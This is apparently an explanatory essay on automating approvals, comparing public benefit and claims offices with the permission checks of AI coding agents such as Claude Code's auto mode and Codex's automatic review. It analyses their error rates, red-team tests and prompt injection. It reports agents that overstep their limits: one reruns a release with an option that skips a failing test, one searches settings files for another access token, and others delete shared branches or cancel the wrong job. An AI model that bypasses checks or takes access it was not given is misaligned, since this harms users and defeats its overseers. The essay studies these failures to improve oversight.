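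Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the model's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It considers auto mode clearly better for people who had switched off permission prompts, and arguably worse for people who read every prompt carefully. Its later study of paid testers suggests that few people read prompts that carefully.

### Changes since March

Auto mode now has more users and stricter rules about consent. It became the default in Claude Code in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the main subscription plans. According to the documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, now start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions at organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with approval prompts.

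The August version added actions that the model should never approve, whatever the user says. The main one is sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic now ranks the rules in a fixed order: absolute blocks, ordinary blocks, exceptions to ordinary blocks, and finally the user's explicit wishes, which can lift any remaining ordinary block.

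Users can lift those ordinary blocks, but Anthropic now requires them to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" does not lift the block, because it does not name the branch. The approval covers a single action unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one. Prohibitions need less precision, so a user who writes "don't push" blocks every push until a later message lifts the ban. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the ban is lost if this removes the user's message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

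The model also gets more information than it did in March. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and gives the model the result. The model takes into account whether a push goes to a public or private repository, since a company's private code should not end up in a public one.

In March, auto mode blocked pushes straight to the main branch, like the one in the clinic's booking website example. The current defaults allow pushes to any branch of the project, including main, unless the content breaks another rule. Other branches whose names mark them as live, such as "production", still get a separate check. The clinic's agent could therefore probably publish its repair without asking anyone, and the developer would have to add a rule to get the prompt back.

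The March error rates are for an older version of the check, which ran on an earlier model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate, which was measured on real overreach.

### Codex: a fence with a reviewer at the gate

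Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, starts from a limit on where it can act instead of a list of action types. By default it has no network access and works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically covers only the current workspace. Codex can act freely inside it and needs approval to reach anything outside.

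Under the automatic review that OpenAI introduced in April 2026, a second agent decides on these requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI:

- Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
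- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3.

OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's model does. According to *Auto-review*, it typically gets the tool results and the agent's comments to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts itself. It could therefore find out where the name "abc123" came from. But it also reads the kind of material that made Anthropic's model worse at recognising overreach. The two companies used different models and tests, so it is hard to say which choice is better.

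Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, so it missed about 10%. This doesn't show that it is safer than Anthropic's check, which missed 17%, because Anthropic's figure comes from real incidents. Anthropic's check did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although the two sets also involved different kinds of harm. Encouragingly for both companies, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and at working out what the user wanted, so the problem of consent may shrink as models improve.

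A denial in Codex has similar consequences to a block in Claude Code. The agent has to find a materially safer way or ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, Codex ends the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, so the system depends on how well the sandbox's boundary is drawn.

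### Confirmations, supervision and handing back control

Agents that book, buy or send things on someone's behalf need other kinds of checkpoint. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe three that OpenAI set out for Operator, its agent for using websites. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user was watching, and declined some high-risk tasks.

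Amazon offers developers two forms of human validation for agents built on its Bedrock service. User confirmation lets a person approve or reject a proposed action. Return of control lets the person change the action's details or add information before it runs. For example, if an agent proposes to book a meeting room for ten people and the user knows that twelve are coming, return of control lets the user correct the number, whereas a rejection would not tell the agent what was wrong.

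By default, CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking but asks before it edits them. Approval for edits lasts until the end of the session, while approval for a command is permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a long line of code will back up a database without changing it.

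A gentler alternative would be to give notice and time to cancel, as in email programs that hold a message for a few seconds after the sender clicks "send". The agent would announce an action and carry it out unless someone objected in time. This saves the user a click, but it counts silence as consent, even when the user is away and hasn't seen the notice.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance from 2026 mostly starts from what an action could do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

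- actions with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal case
- actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

Under the framework, requests for approval should also be short and make the risk clear, without pages of raw logs. When an agent submits a whole plan, the reviewer may do better to edit it than to accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects the action. If the supervisor can't be reached, IMDA recommends denying the action, whereas notice with time to cancel would let it go ahead.

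*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published with other cyber security agencies, calls for mandatory human approval of decision-making steps. It also suggests that several agents should agree before one of them takes an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve when the stakes are high. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance's examples of serious errors, including system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. In August, after an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says designers should build approvals into an agent's decision logic so that the agent can't bypass them.

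Auto mode meets these recommendations only in part. A user who writes "force-push this branch" has approved an irreversible action in advance, and the model only confirms that approval. But if the model treats a vaguer request as permission, the action runs without anyone's approval. Most of the March misses that Anthropic examined were of this kind. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

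Some users have set similar limits themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at companies that use Claude Code. One at Garner Health, a healthcare technology firm, set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. Another, at the software company Gusto, checks every step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

### A check that can say no

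A check on an AI agent's actions can follow the public offices' rule of automating approvals and leaving refusals to people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a tool that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and referred the rest to a person through Slack, but it could not refuse any. Zhou dropped the tool when Anthropic released auto mode.

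| Arrangement | What happens when the check does not approve |
|---|---|
| ACC and IRCC | An officer decides |
| Nuro's earlier tool | A person decides |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | The check refuses and the agent looks for another way; a person decides after repeated blocks |
| Automatic review in Codex | The reviewer refuses and the agent finds a safer way or asks the user; repeated denials end the turn |

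Auto mode and Codex's automatic review are therefore not approval-only, probably because sending every possible refusal to a person would create too much work. At Nuro's rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would send a person 100 requests. ACC employs staff to handle the claims its software refers, but a developer who starts an agent usually wants to do something else while it runs. When the check can refuse, the agent deals with most refusals itself, as it did after 4 of the 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot.

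The drawback is that a person may never correct a mistaken refusal. An officer who receives a valid claim can approve it. When Claude Code blocks an action by mistake, it notifies the user and lists the action so the user can still approve it, but by then the agent may have finished the job in a clumsier way. When auto mode runs unattended, there may be nobody to notify. In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic says the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

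## Why a wrong approval means something different for an agent

People who call a decision "benign" may mean any of four things: that it gives someone what they asked for, that little depends on it, that someone can undo it, or that it is routine. A sprained ankle claim at ACC has all four properties: the claimant gets what they want, the treatment is cheap, ACC can withdraw cover later, and assessors have seen thousands of sprained ankles. Letting a computer approve a claim like that is easy to justify, but it is harder when a case has only some of these properties, as often happens with AI agents.

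### Four meanings of "benign"

Each property can occur without the other three, as these invented cases show.

| Property | A public decision with only this property | An agent's action with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The police grant a firearms licence to a man with an unusual history of threats | At the user's request, the agent runs a one-off script that erases old customer records |
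| Low in stakes | A council turns down a juggler's odd request to perform at Saturday's fair | Unasked, the agent deletes its notes from a failed experiment |
| Reversible | A regulator freezes a charity's bank account during an unusual inquiry | Unasked, the agent switches off a hospital server's alarms in an odd attempt to find a fault |
| Routine | A benefits office withholds a week's allowance because a carer earned a penny too much | The agent runs the standard command for wiping a test database, but on the live one |

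The firearms licence is favourable to the applicant and dangerous to the people he has threatened, who have no part in the application.

The carer's case is based on Britain's Carer's Allowance, which pays £83.30 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. They may earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earns a penny more loses the whole £83.30 (Sayce, 2025, *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*). The sum is small for a government, but a family without savings may fall behind on the rent without it, and a back payment months later won't return a home they have lost.

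An action that is reversible at first can also become irreversible. If the regulator unfreezes the charity's account the next day, the freeze does little harm, but after three months the charity may have closed.

Official rules differ in which of these properties they are based on. Canada's four impact levels depend mainly on stakes and reversibility, while Finland's main test is whether a case is routine. Routine cases can include very important decisions. According to the Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision*, a computer can grant citizenship in certain cases where the applicant meets the legal requirements.

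### The argument for letting a computer approve

Public bodies rarely set out their reasons as a formal argument, but approval-only automation seems to rest on four premises:

1. A wrong approval does less harm than a wrong refusal.
2. Someone can find a wrong approval and undo it.
3. The office can judge each case by itself.
4. Applicants cannot easily influence how the software sorts them.

If the first is true, approvals are safer to automate than refusals. The rest are reasons to expect mistakes to stay few and small.

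### Who pays for a mistake

Several legal systems treat favourable automated decisions more leniently than unfavourable ones. European data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a computer. Germany lifts this right for insurance services when the customer's request was fulfilled, according to DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. Finland normally allows an automated decision about a person only if they can appeal to the authority for full redress. The KEHA Centre, a Finnish employment agency, cites an exception in *Automated decision-making* (2024), its decision to automate some of its work. No such appeal is necessary if the computer approves one party's claim and the matter concerns nobody else.

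That last condition would exclude the firearms licence, and it could also matter for smaller things. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, mentions noise approvals for drones, where a computer can approve low-risk applications. An approval that pleases the drone's owner still exposes the neighbours to the noise.

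Even when no neighbour is involved, somebody pays for a wrong approval, but it hurts less than a wrong refusal partly because the harm is spread so thinly. Britain spent about £380 billion on its Covid response and lost an estimated £10.9 billion of it to fraud and error, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). The loss was just under 3% of the spending, and it was spread over all taxpayers, so no single taxpayer noticed it. The same money would have paid for eight years of free school meals for 2.7 million children, according to an estimate in the UK government's *Covid fraud cost UK taxpayer £10.9 billion, reveals independent report* (2025).

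The premise also doesn't show that a person must make every refusal. The Attorney-General's Department considers approval-only automation an option for particularly sensitive decisions, but objects that it can add cost and delay without any benefit. If a payment is for adults and the applicant is 16, an officer would have to refuse it just as a computer would. Waiting for an officer is worthwhile only if the officer might reach a different answer. Finland's Legal Register Centre accordingly uses a computer to make some negative decisions, which the people affected can have reviewed (*Automated decision-making*).

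A rough calculation shows how much depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a case deserves refusal, *A* the cost of a wrong approval, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal or block, and *c* the cost of asking a person, who for simplicity always decides correctly. The expected costs of the three options are

$$\text{approve: } qA \qquad \text{refuse: } (1-q)R \qquad \text{ask: } c$$

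Suppose that in a benefits office a wrong approval costs $80, a wrong refusal does the applicant $2,000 of harm, and an officer's time costs $10 per case. The computer should approve a case if the chance that it deserves refusal is below 12.5%, and refuse it only if that chance is above 99.5%. An officer should decide the cases in between. This policy is very nearly the approval-only rule.

Now suppose an agent wants to delete something. A wrong deletion costs $5,000, a wrong block costs 10 cents because the agent tries something else, and interrupting the user costs $1. The check should approve the deletion only if the chance that it is wrong is below about 1 in 50,000, and block it otherwise. Asking the user is never the cheapest option. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer might let a check refuse actions by itself while a benefits office would not let software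 refuse claims.

The numbers reflect a difference in who is asking. An applicant suffers if the office refuses a benefit, but an agent loses nothing when a check blocks its command. According to Anthropic, a false block usually means just one retry. A wrong approval can do far more harm to the user, or to someone who has never heard of the agent.

Some blocks do much more harm than that. If a check stops an agent halfway through moving a database, the half-moved database may be worse than either the old or the new one. The agent may also have no other way to do the job. In those cases *R* is large again, and asking a person makes sense.

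### Finding the mistake and undoing it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) tells Australian agencies to apply more scrutiny, and to have a plan ready for correcting errors, when a decision could seriously harm someone. They need less scrutiny for decisions with brief effects that are easier to reverse.

An office can have evidence of a wrong payment and still not act on it, as happened with Carer's Allowance in Britain. The tax authority alerts the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) when a carer may have earned too much. Sayce found that DWP examined only about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024 because that was enough to meet its financial targets. Overpaid carers whose alerts were not examined kept receiving the allowance, and their debts grew. In 2023/24, DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000.

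Recovering the money then hurt the people who had received it. Carers told Sayce that the debts had damaged their health, and some had hidden the debts from close relatives out of shame. Many could not have known they were over the limit, because the rules on what counted as earnings were unclear. For them, a refusal at the start would have been less harmful than an approval that DWP reversed years later. DWP has since committed to checking every alert.

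Some laws protect people who relied on an official mistake. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of rules that cancel a debt if the person took the money in good faith and repaying it would cause severe hardship. Such rules are humane, but they prevent the office from fully undoing the wrong approval.

Fraud is even harder to reverse. By June 2026, the UK government had recovered £1.8 billion of the £10.9 billion, about a sixth. Many of the companies involved no longer existed. Parliament had to extend the time limit for civil claims over Covid fraud against public authorities from six years to twelve. The Treasury now encourages departments to budget for the clean-up at the start of any future crisis programme.

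Public offices can correct a wrong approval only if someone looks for mistakes early, and the same is true of agents. Some of an agent's mistakes are much easier to correct than a benefits office's. With version control, for example, the user can restore a changed file in seconds. But nobody can take back a password once a stranger has read it, and payments and emails often can't be reversed either.

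One case from Anthropic's internal incident log falls in between. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches can exist on the user's computer and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and gave the command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their computer.

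A colleague who still has a copy can often restore a deleted branch. But first somebody has to notice that it's gone, and hardly anyone looks at old branches. People may discover the deletion only months later, when the last copy has disappeared too. As with the unread alerts at DWP, being able to correct a mistake helps little if nobody finds it in time.

### Judging one step at a time

Finnish authorities may automate only matters that need no case-by-case consideration. According to the KEHA Centre, these are matters where the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts, or where the authority has always decided cases of that type in the same way. If part of a case needs judgement, an official can assess that part and leave the rest to the computer. If the agency invites a jobseeker to comment and they volunteer a statement, the statement goes to an official. This works because one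 jobseeker's claim rarely changes the right answer to another's.

Even public offices get into trouble, though, when they take connected decisions separately. A carer who earns £150 one week and £230 the next averages £190 a week, which is under the limit. If each week is judged separately, the carer is over the limit in the second week and loses that week's allowance. According to the British government's website, DWP may average carers' earnings, but staff told Sayce that this almost never happens.

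Many carers also receive Universal Credit, another benefit, which DWP reduces by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance. A carer who was overpaid Carer's Allowance has therefore often received too little Universal Credit. But the computer systems for the two benefits don't exchange this information, so a carer can repay the whole debt without getting the money DWP owes them.

Agents face this problem all the time, because their actions are steps in a single task. One example is the agent that had to guess which job a user meant by "cancel my job". It first listed the jobs on the cluster, which was harmless. It then chose the job with the closest name, but it did this in its reasoning, so there was no action to check. Finally, it cancelled that job, which is something cluster users do every day. The mistake was the guess between the two actions, and both would have been fine if the agent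 had picked the right job.

Small steps can also add up to something that isn't apparent from any one of them. In another incident from Anthropic's log, an agent could not log in to a service, so it searched one settings file after another for a different access token. Programmers open settings files constantly, but searching through all of them for a token is an attempt to get access that the user never gave, and the token might have been meant for a different task.

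Anthropic's check has more context than software that scores an isolated claim, because it also reads the agent's earlier actions. But it doesn't get the results of the agent's searches, so in the job case it could not have checked whose job the agent had found.

The number of steps matters as well. If each approved action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious accident in 1,000 actions is

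$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 10\%$$

An insurer that approves 1,000 claims at the same error rate also has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake, but each mistake affects only one claim. An agent's mistake can affect the whole project, including the 999 steps that went well.

### Who can influence the sorting

Applicants who know the rules can influence the sorting to some extent. The Attorney-General's Department warns that publishing an agency's complete rules may help fraudsters write applications that pass. It has to weigh this risk against a recommendation from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. The commission wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available so that independent experts could find errors.

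One protection is to use facts that the applicant doesn't control. The KEHA Centre compares what jobseekers declare with other information it holds, and a discrepancy can send the case to an official. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, departments completing Canada's impact assessment answer questions about the risk that people will exploit the system. Many of Britain's pandemic schemes started without early safeguards, and lenders have reported almost £1.9 billion of suspected fraud in the Bounce Back Loan Scheme alone.

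An agent can get round a check much more easily than an applicant can, even without bad intent. It writes the commands that the check evaluates. When the check blocks one, the agent gets the reason at once and can try a different version seconds later. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an automatic test stopped an agent from releasing some software, so the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the test, presumably just to finish the job.

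Repeated attempts weaken a check. Suppose each overreaching attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, which was auto mode's miss rate in the March 2026 test. If an agent made three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance will be lower for an agent that takes the first refusal seriously and may be higher for one that learns from each refusal how to phrase the next attempt. Limits on repeated blocks are useful for this reason, as well as for catching false blocks.

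An attacker can also influence an agent by hiding instructions in a web page. An agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from the user, which is called prompt injection. This is like a stranger writing on an applicant's form after the applicant has signed it.

Anthropic keeps such material away from the model that checks the agent's actions. It also uses a program that scans the material before the agent reads it and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner and then make the agent choose an action that looks safe and seems to fit the user's request. This is harder than doing only one of these, but still possible.

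### Making mistakes cheap again

Developers can restore some of the conditions that make automatic approval reasonable in a public office, mostly by changing what an agent can do.

A sandbox keeps the damage inside a closed area. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Version control makes changes to files reversible. In the earlier calculation, if a wrong approval costs 50 cents instead of $5,000, the check can approve any action with less than a 1 in 6 chance of being a mistake, even though the agent is no more reliable.

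Delayed execution can do the same for some deletions and messages. For example, a server could move deleted branches to a bin and empty it after 30 days, though this helps only if somebody checks the bin before then.

Narrow permissions would have worked well for "cancel my job". If the cluster lets an agent cancel only jobs that its own user started, a bad guess can still destroy a day of the user's own work, but not a colleague's. No model has to work out who owns the job, because the cluster already has that information. But someone has to set up the permissions, and people in a hurry tend to give an agent all the access they have themselves.

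A whole plan gives the user context that single steps lack. "Delete these 14 branches from the team's server" is a much better question than a prompt for one command, because the user can see that the agent has misunderstood which branches they meant. But the agent may depart from the plan when something unexpected happens, so a check still has to compare its actions with the plan. The agent also writes the plan and may make a risky step sound safe, so the owner of each branch and the date of its last change should come straight from the server.

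### The people who are left waiting

A critic could object that approval-only automation can do harm even when every approval is correct. Applicants whom the computer does not approve stay in the queue while others skip it, and a delay can be almost as bad as a refusal, for example when a visa to attend a wedding arrives after the wedding.

The usual reply is that everyone gains because officers have more time for the remaining cases, but that depends on staffing. Suppose 20 officers each decide 50 applications a week, and software then takes over 600 of the 1,000. The software has taken the easy cases, so the other 400 will be slower to decide. If they take twice as long as the old average, the office still needs 16 officers. An office that keeps only 8, which would have been enough at the old pace, will fall behind by 200 cases a week, and everyone in that growing queue will be someone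 the software did not approve.

The objection is therefore sound if an office counts the automated cases as savings and cuts its staff in proportion, but weaker if it keeps enough officers for the hard cases. Measured waiting times can show which it has done. Even with enough officers, some unfairness remains if the software tends to pass over certain groups, because they will wait longer than others, even if no longer than before.

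The objection is weaker for agents because the user who waits for a blocked action has usually also saved time on all the others. It applies more when several people depend on one reviewer. If only one engineer approves changes to a company's live systems, a colleague's agent can fill the queue with requests and delay everyone else's.

### When the premises hold for agents

None of the four premises holds for agents in general, but each holds under certain conditions.

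- **A wrong approval does less harm than a wrong block** only if the action affects nobody but the user and its effects are small or easy to undo. For most deletions, payments and messages, the opposite is true.
- **Someone can find and undo a wrong approval** if a backup exists before the agent acts and somebody checks the result while the backup is still there. A record of the agent's actions helps with finding the mistake, but doesn't repair it.
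- **A check can judge actions one at a time** if they are independent, or if it also has the earlier steps and the facts the agent relied on. For long tasks, it is better to judge the plan and then check that the agent keeps to it.
- **The agent cannot easily influence the sorting** if the decision rests on things it can't change, such as file ownership or the limits of a sandbox. This is the least secure of the four when a model has to judge commands that the agent wrote.

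How much a wrong approval matters depends mostly on whether the user can undo the action. If they can undo it completely, it matters less that the check misjudged it, that it was part of a longer chain, or that the agent found a clever way to phrase it. An office can approve a doubtful claim because doing so favours the claimant and costs little. Whether an agent's action favours the user is a poor guide to whether it should be approved, since the user who wanted the old branches gone would have got more or less what they asked for.

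## Setting the boundary between tiers and checking what passes

Any scheme that automates approvals needs a line between the cases that pass automatically and the cases that go to a person. The earlier comparison assumed the person always decides correctly, which made asking a person look better than it often is. A more realistic comparison includes the chance that the person misses a problem.

### When it pays to ask

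Let *p* be the chance that approving a case is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *h* the chance that a reviewer notices, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it falls to *p*(1 − *h*)*L*, but *c* comes on top. So a review pays only if

$$pL - p(1-h)L > c, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p\,h\,L > c$$

Suppose an agent proposes a command that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, and answering the prompt costs $2 of a developer's time. The expected damage is $10, so the prompt is worth its cost only if the reviewer notices more than 20% of bad commands. A reviewer who notices 90% saves $9 on average, but one who notices 15% saves only $1.50, which is less than the prompt costs.

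A detection rate of 15% is slightly higher than the rate in Anthropic's study, where paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. The rate falls as people see more prompts, so each extra prompt makes the others a little less useful. Adding a prompt can therefore be a bad idea even if it passes the test by itself.

The value of *p* should be the chance of a mistake among the cases that reach the reviewer. If an automatic check has examined the command first and misses 17% of dangerous ones, as auto mode did in March, the chance that a command it approves is dangerous drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,000. Even a perfect reviewer would then save only $1.70 on average for $2 of work. But if the possible loss is $100,000, a perfect reviewer saves $17 on average, and asking a person is worth the $2 as long as they catch at least about 12% of the dangerous commands. It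 therefore makes sense to reserve people's attention for the few actions with very high stakes.

The formula also assumes that whoever decides whether to require a review bears the loss. This is largely true of ACC, which pays for its staff's time and for any claim it wrongly accepts. A developer alone loses time to each interruption, but colleagues share the loss if an agent deletes a branch they were using. Suppose the developer notices 30% of bad commands. In the original example, each prompt then saves $3 and costs $2. But if half of the loss would fall on colleagues, the developer personally saves only $1.50 and has a reason to switch the prompts off.

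### How ACC moved its line

ACC's models give every claim a score, so ACC could set the threshold for acceptance quite precisely. Before the launch, it tested several thresholds on claims from the second half of 2016. For each one, it counted the diagnoses that the model would have accepted but ACC had later declined. The last column below is calculated from ACC's figures.

| Share accepted automatically | Lowest score accepted | Later declined, among all accepted | Later declined, among those added by this step |
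|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.43% | 132 of 89,879 (0.15%) | |
| 80% | 99.09% | 218 of 102,718 (0.21%) | 86 of 12,839 (0.7%) |
| 90% | 97.73% | 409 of 115,558 (0.35%) | 191 of 12,840 (1.5%) |

An agency that moves a threshold should look at the last column. Going from 70% to 90% raises the overall share of later declines only from 0.15% to 0.35%, but the share among the diagnoses that the move adds is about 1.1%, seven times the share among the first 70%. Most of these declines were not the model's fault, since ACC had usually received new information in the meantime. But we would expect this pattern from any decent score, because the easy cases come first and each further step adds harder ones.

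ACC started cautiously in September 2018. In the first week, the software accepted 60% of 33,000 claims, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). ACC's target excludes specialist claims, the roughly 5% that always go to staff. By that measure, the software accepted 70% at first.

According to the internal reviews in ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), the software referred so many claims at 70% that the assessors came under considerable pressure and their performance suffered. With about 45,000 new claims a week, they would have received nearly 13,000 non-specialist ones. The automatic decisions had been accurate, so ACC lowered the thresholds after four weeks. It lowered them again in early 2019 to reach 90%, which would have cut weekly referrals to a little over 4,000.

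At the 2019 review's figure of about 650 a week, staff would have checked some 2,600 accepted claims in four weeks. Even if they had found no errors, this would only have ruled out an error rate above roughly 1 in 900. ACC also had its pre-launch tests, so the decision wasn't reckless, but the assessors' workload seems to have prompted it at least as much as the error data did.

ACC moved the boundary three more times in 2020. It raised the target to 95% during the Covid lockdown, when its offices were shut, and lowered it to 93% afterwards. It then returned to 95% "to support new ways of working", making the emergency setting its normal one.

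The 2020 review warned against lowering the probability threshold further, although there was an "appetite" at ACC for fewer referrals. It suggested that ACC might instead raise the cost limit below which the software accepts slightly doubtful claims, at the risk of accepting doubtful claims that cost more. The warning makes sense because ACC accepts only about 97% of all claims, so a system that accepts 95% automatically can't go much higher without accepting some that should be refused.

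People still work on more claims than a 95% acceptance rate might suggest. In late 2020, only about 65% of all claims went from the doctor's form to a decision without anyone at ACC handling them. Many of the others needed some manual work before the model could score them.

### What the weekly checks found

Each week, ACC's lodgement team checks about 650 claims that the model has classed as acceptable. If a claim looks doubtful, the team passes it to a cover assessor, and if the assessor declines it, ACC counts it as a false approval. By October 2019 the team had checked 37,000 claims, and the checks had revealed the 7 false approvals mentioned earlier.

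In its first year, the system took 1.18 million claims from lodgement to acceptance. At the same error rate, about 220 of them would have been wrong. Because this estimate is based on only seven errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 90 to 460. The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that ACC picks the 650 claims at random, which the review does not specify, and that the checkers notice every mistake. If they noticed half, the estimate and both ends of the interval would double.

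Nicholson Consulting, which helped to build the models, advised ACC to rebuild them if staff ever found more than 30 false approvals in 20,000 checks. The highest count so far had been 5. A threshold of 30 is fairly lenient, since an error rate just below it would mean nearly 1,800 false approvals a year. It can also be slow to reveal a problem. If the error rate suddenly rose to 0.3%, the checkers would find about two false approvals a week and would take about 15 weeks to reach 30. By then the software would have made around 1,000.

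Most of the false approvals happened because the models cannot recognise when a form fails to describe an accident that could have caused the injury. The 2020 review describes the same gap, and ACC was still considering new text analysis software to close it. The mistakes were rare, but because most had the same cause, they could become common if ACC received more forms of this kind.

Clients did get faster answers. The share of simple claims that ACC approved within an hour rose from under 20% before the change to 65% afterwards. The average time fell much less, from 14 hours to about 12.5, presumably because the claims that still needed manual work kept the average high. According to ACC's more recent *Injury claim statistics*, of the new claims it accepted in 2025, it accepted 65% within a minute and 88% within 24 hours. Complicated claims took 39 days on average.

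The software accepted about 90% of non-specialist claims from both men and women, and from every ethnic group except Asian clients, for whom it accepted 92%. ACC says this is because Asian clients lodge relatively few claims for hernias, sunburn and other conditions that it usually declines. As a result, 8% of Asian clients' claims went to staff, a share one-fifth smaller than the roughly 10% for other groups.

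Equal acceptance rates are some evidence against the most obvious kind of bias, but they don't show that the software is equally accurate for everyone. It could accept 90% of the claims from each of two groups and still make more mistakes with one of them. With only 7 known false approvals, ACC could not have measured such a difference.

### When the model and the staff agree

ACC staff do the weekly checks, and the model learned from past staff decisions, so if staff misunderstand the law, the checkers are unlikely to notice the same mistake in the model's decisions. The checks can therefore show that the software decides much as ACC's staff would, which is useful, but not that its decisions are correct.

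Before the launch, ACC asked an expert to review 329 claims that staff had declined but the model would have accepted. The expert set aside 200 of them because other rules would have removed them before they reached the model. The expert agreed with the staff on 119 of the remaining 129 and with the model on 10, so the staff had been wrong in about 8% of these disputes. Five of the 10 came from the tenth of claims with the highest scores, where the expert agreed with the staff on only 8. These numbers are tiny, but when staff decline a very ordinary claim, they may well have made a mistake.

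The exercise covered only disagreements. Where the model and the staff had both accepted a claim, nobody asked for a third opinion.

The same exercise gives some reason to think the weekly checkers may miss errors. At the 90% threshold, ACC had later declined 0.35% of the diagnoses that the model would have accepted. If a little over a third of those were real mistakes by the model, as in the expert's sample, the true error rate was about 0.13%. The weekly checks found an error rate of 0.02%. Checkers who missed most of the errors would have produced this gap, but there are other possible explanations. The test counted diagnoses instead of whole claims, ACC added warning terms such as "yawn" after a pre-launch audit, and the threshold was stricter for part of the first year. An error rate of 0.13% would mean about 1,500 wrong acceptances in the first year instead of 220.

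### Nobody complains about an approval

Clients may reveal ACC's mistake by complaining when it wrongly declines a claim, but they have no reason to complain when it wrongly accepts one, so somebody has to look for wrongly accepted claims to find them.

ACC saw a small example of this in a separate set of models that play no part in decisions on cover. These models read the description of each accident and fill in its cause and circumstances for the statistics. One reduced the word "bit" to "bite", so it tended to record people who had been hit by a bit of wood as injured by an animal. ACC found that results like these were distorting its reports on injury prevention and changed 31 of the 229 models. In this case, someone was using the output and could see that the numbers had shifted. If ACC accepts an invalid claim for a sprained wrist, the claim does not feed into anything that would look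 odd as a result.

Random checks fill this gap, and Germany requires them by law. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue an income tax assessment without any official reading the return. Software called a risk management system searches each return for items that might need checking, such as a figure that differs sharply from the previous year's. If it finds none, the assessment can go out automatically; otherwise, it flags the items for an official to check.

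Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets four minimum conditions for such a system, in the English version reproduced in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
- Officials must review the cases that the system picks out.
- Officials must be able to select further cases themselves.
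- The authorities must regularly review whether the system is achieving its aims.

The first condition, random checks, makes the fourth possible. Officials who look only at flagged returns learn how often the flags were right, but not what the software missed. The random checks are even more important because the law forbids publishing details of the system if this could endanger lawful and consistent taxation, so outsiders can't examine the rules.

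### What German auditors found

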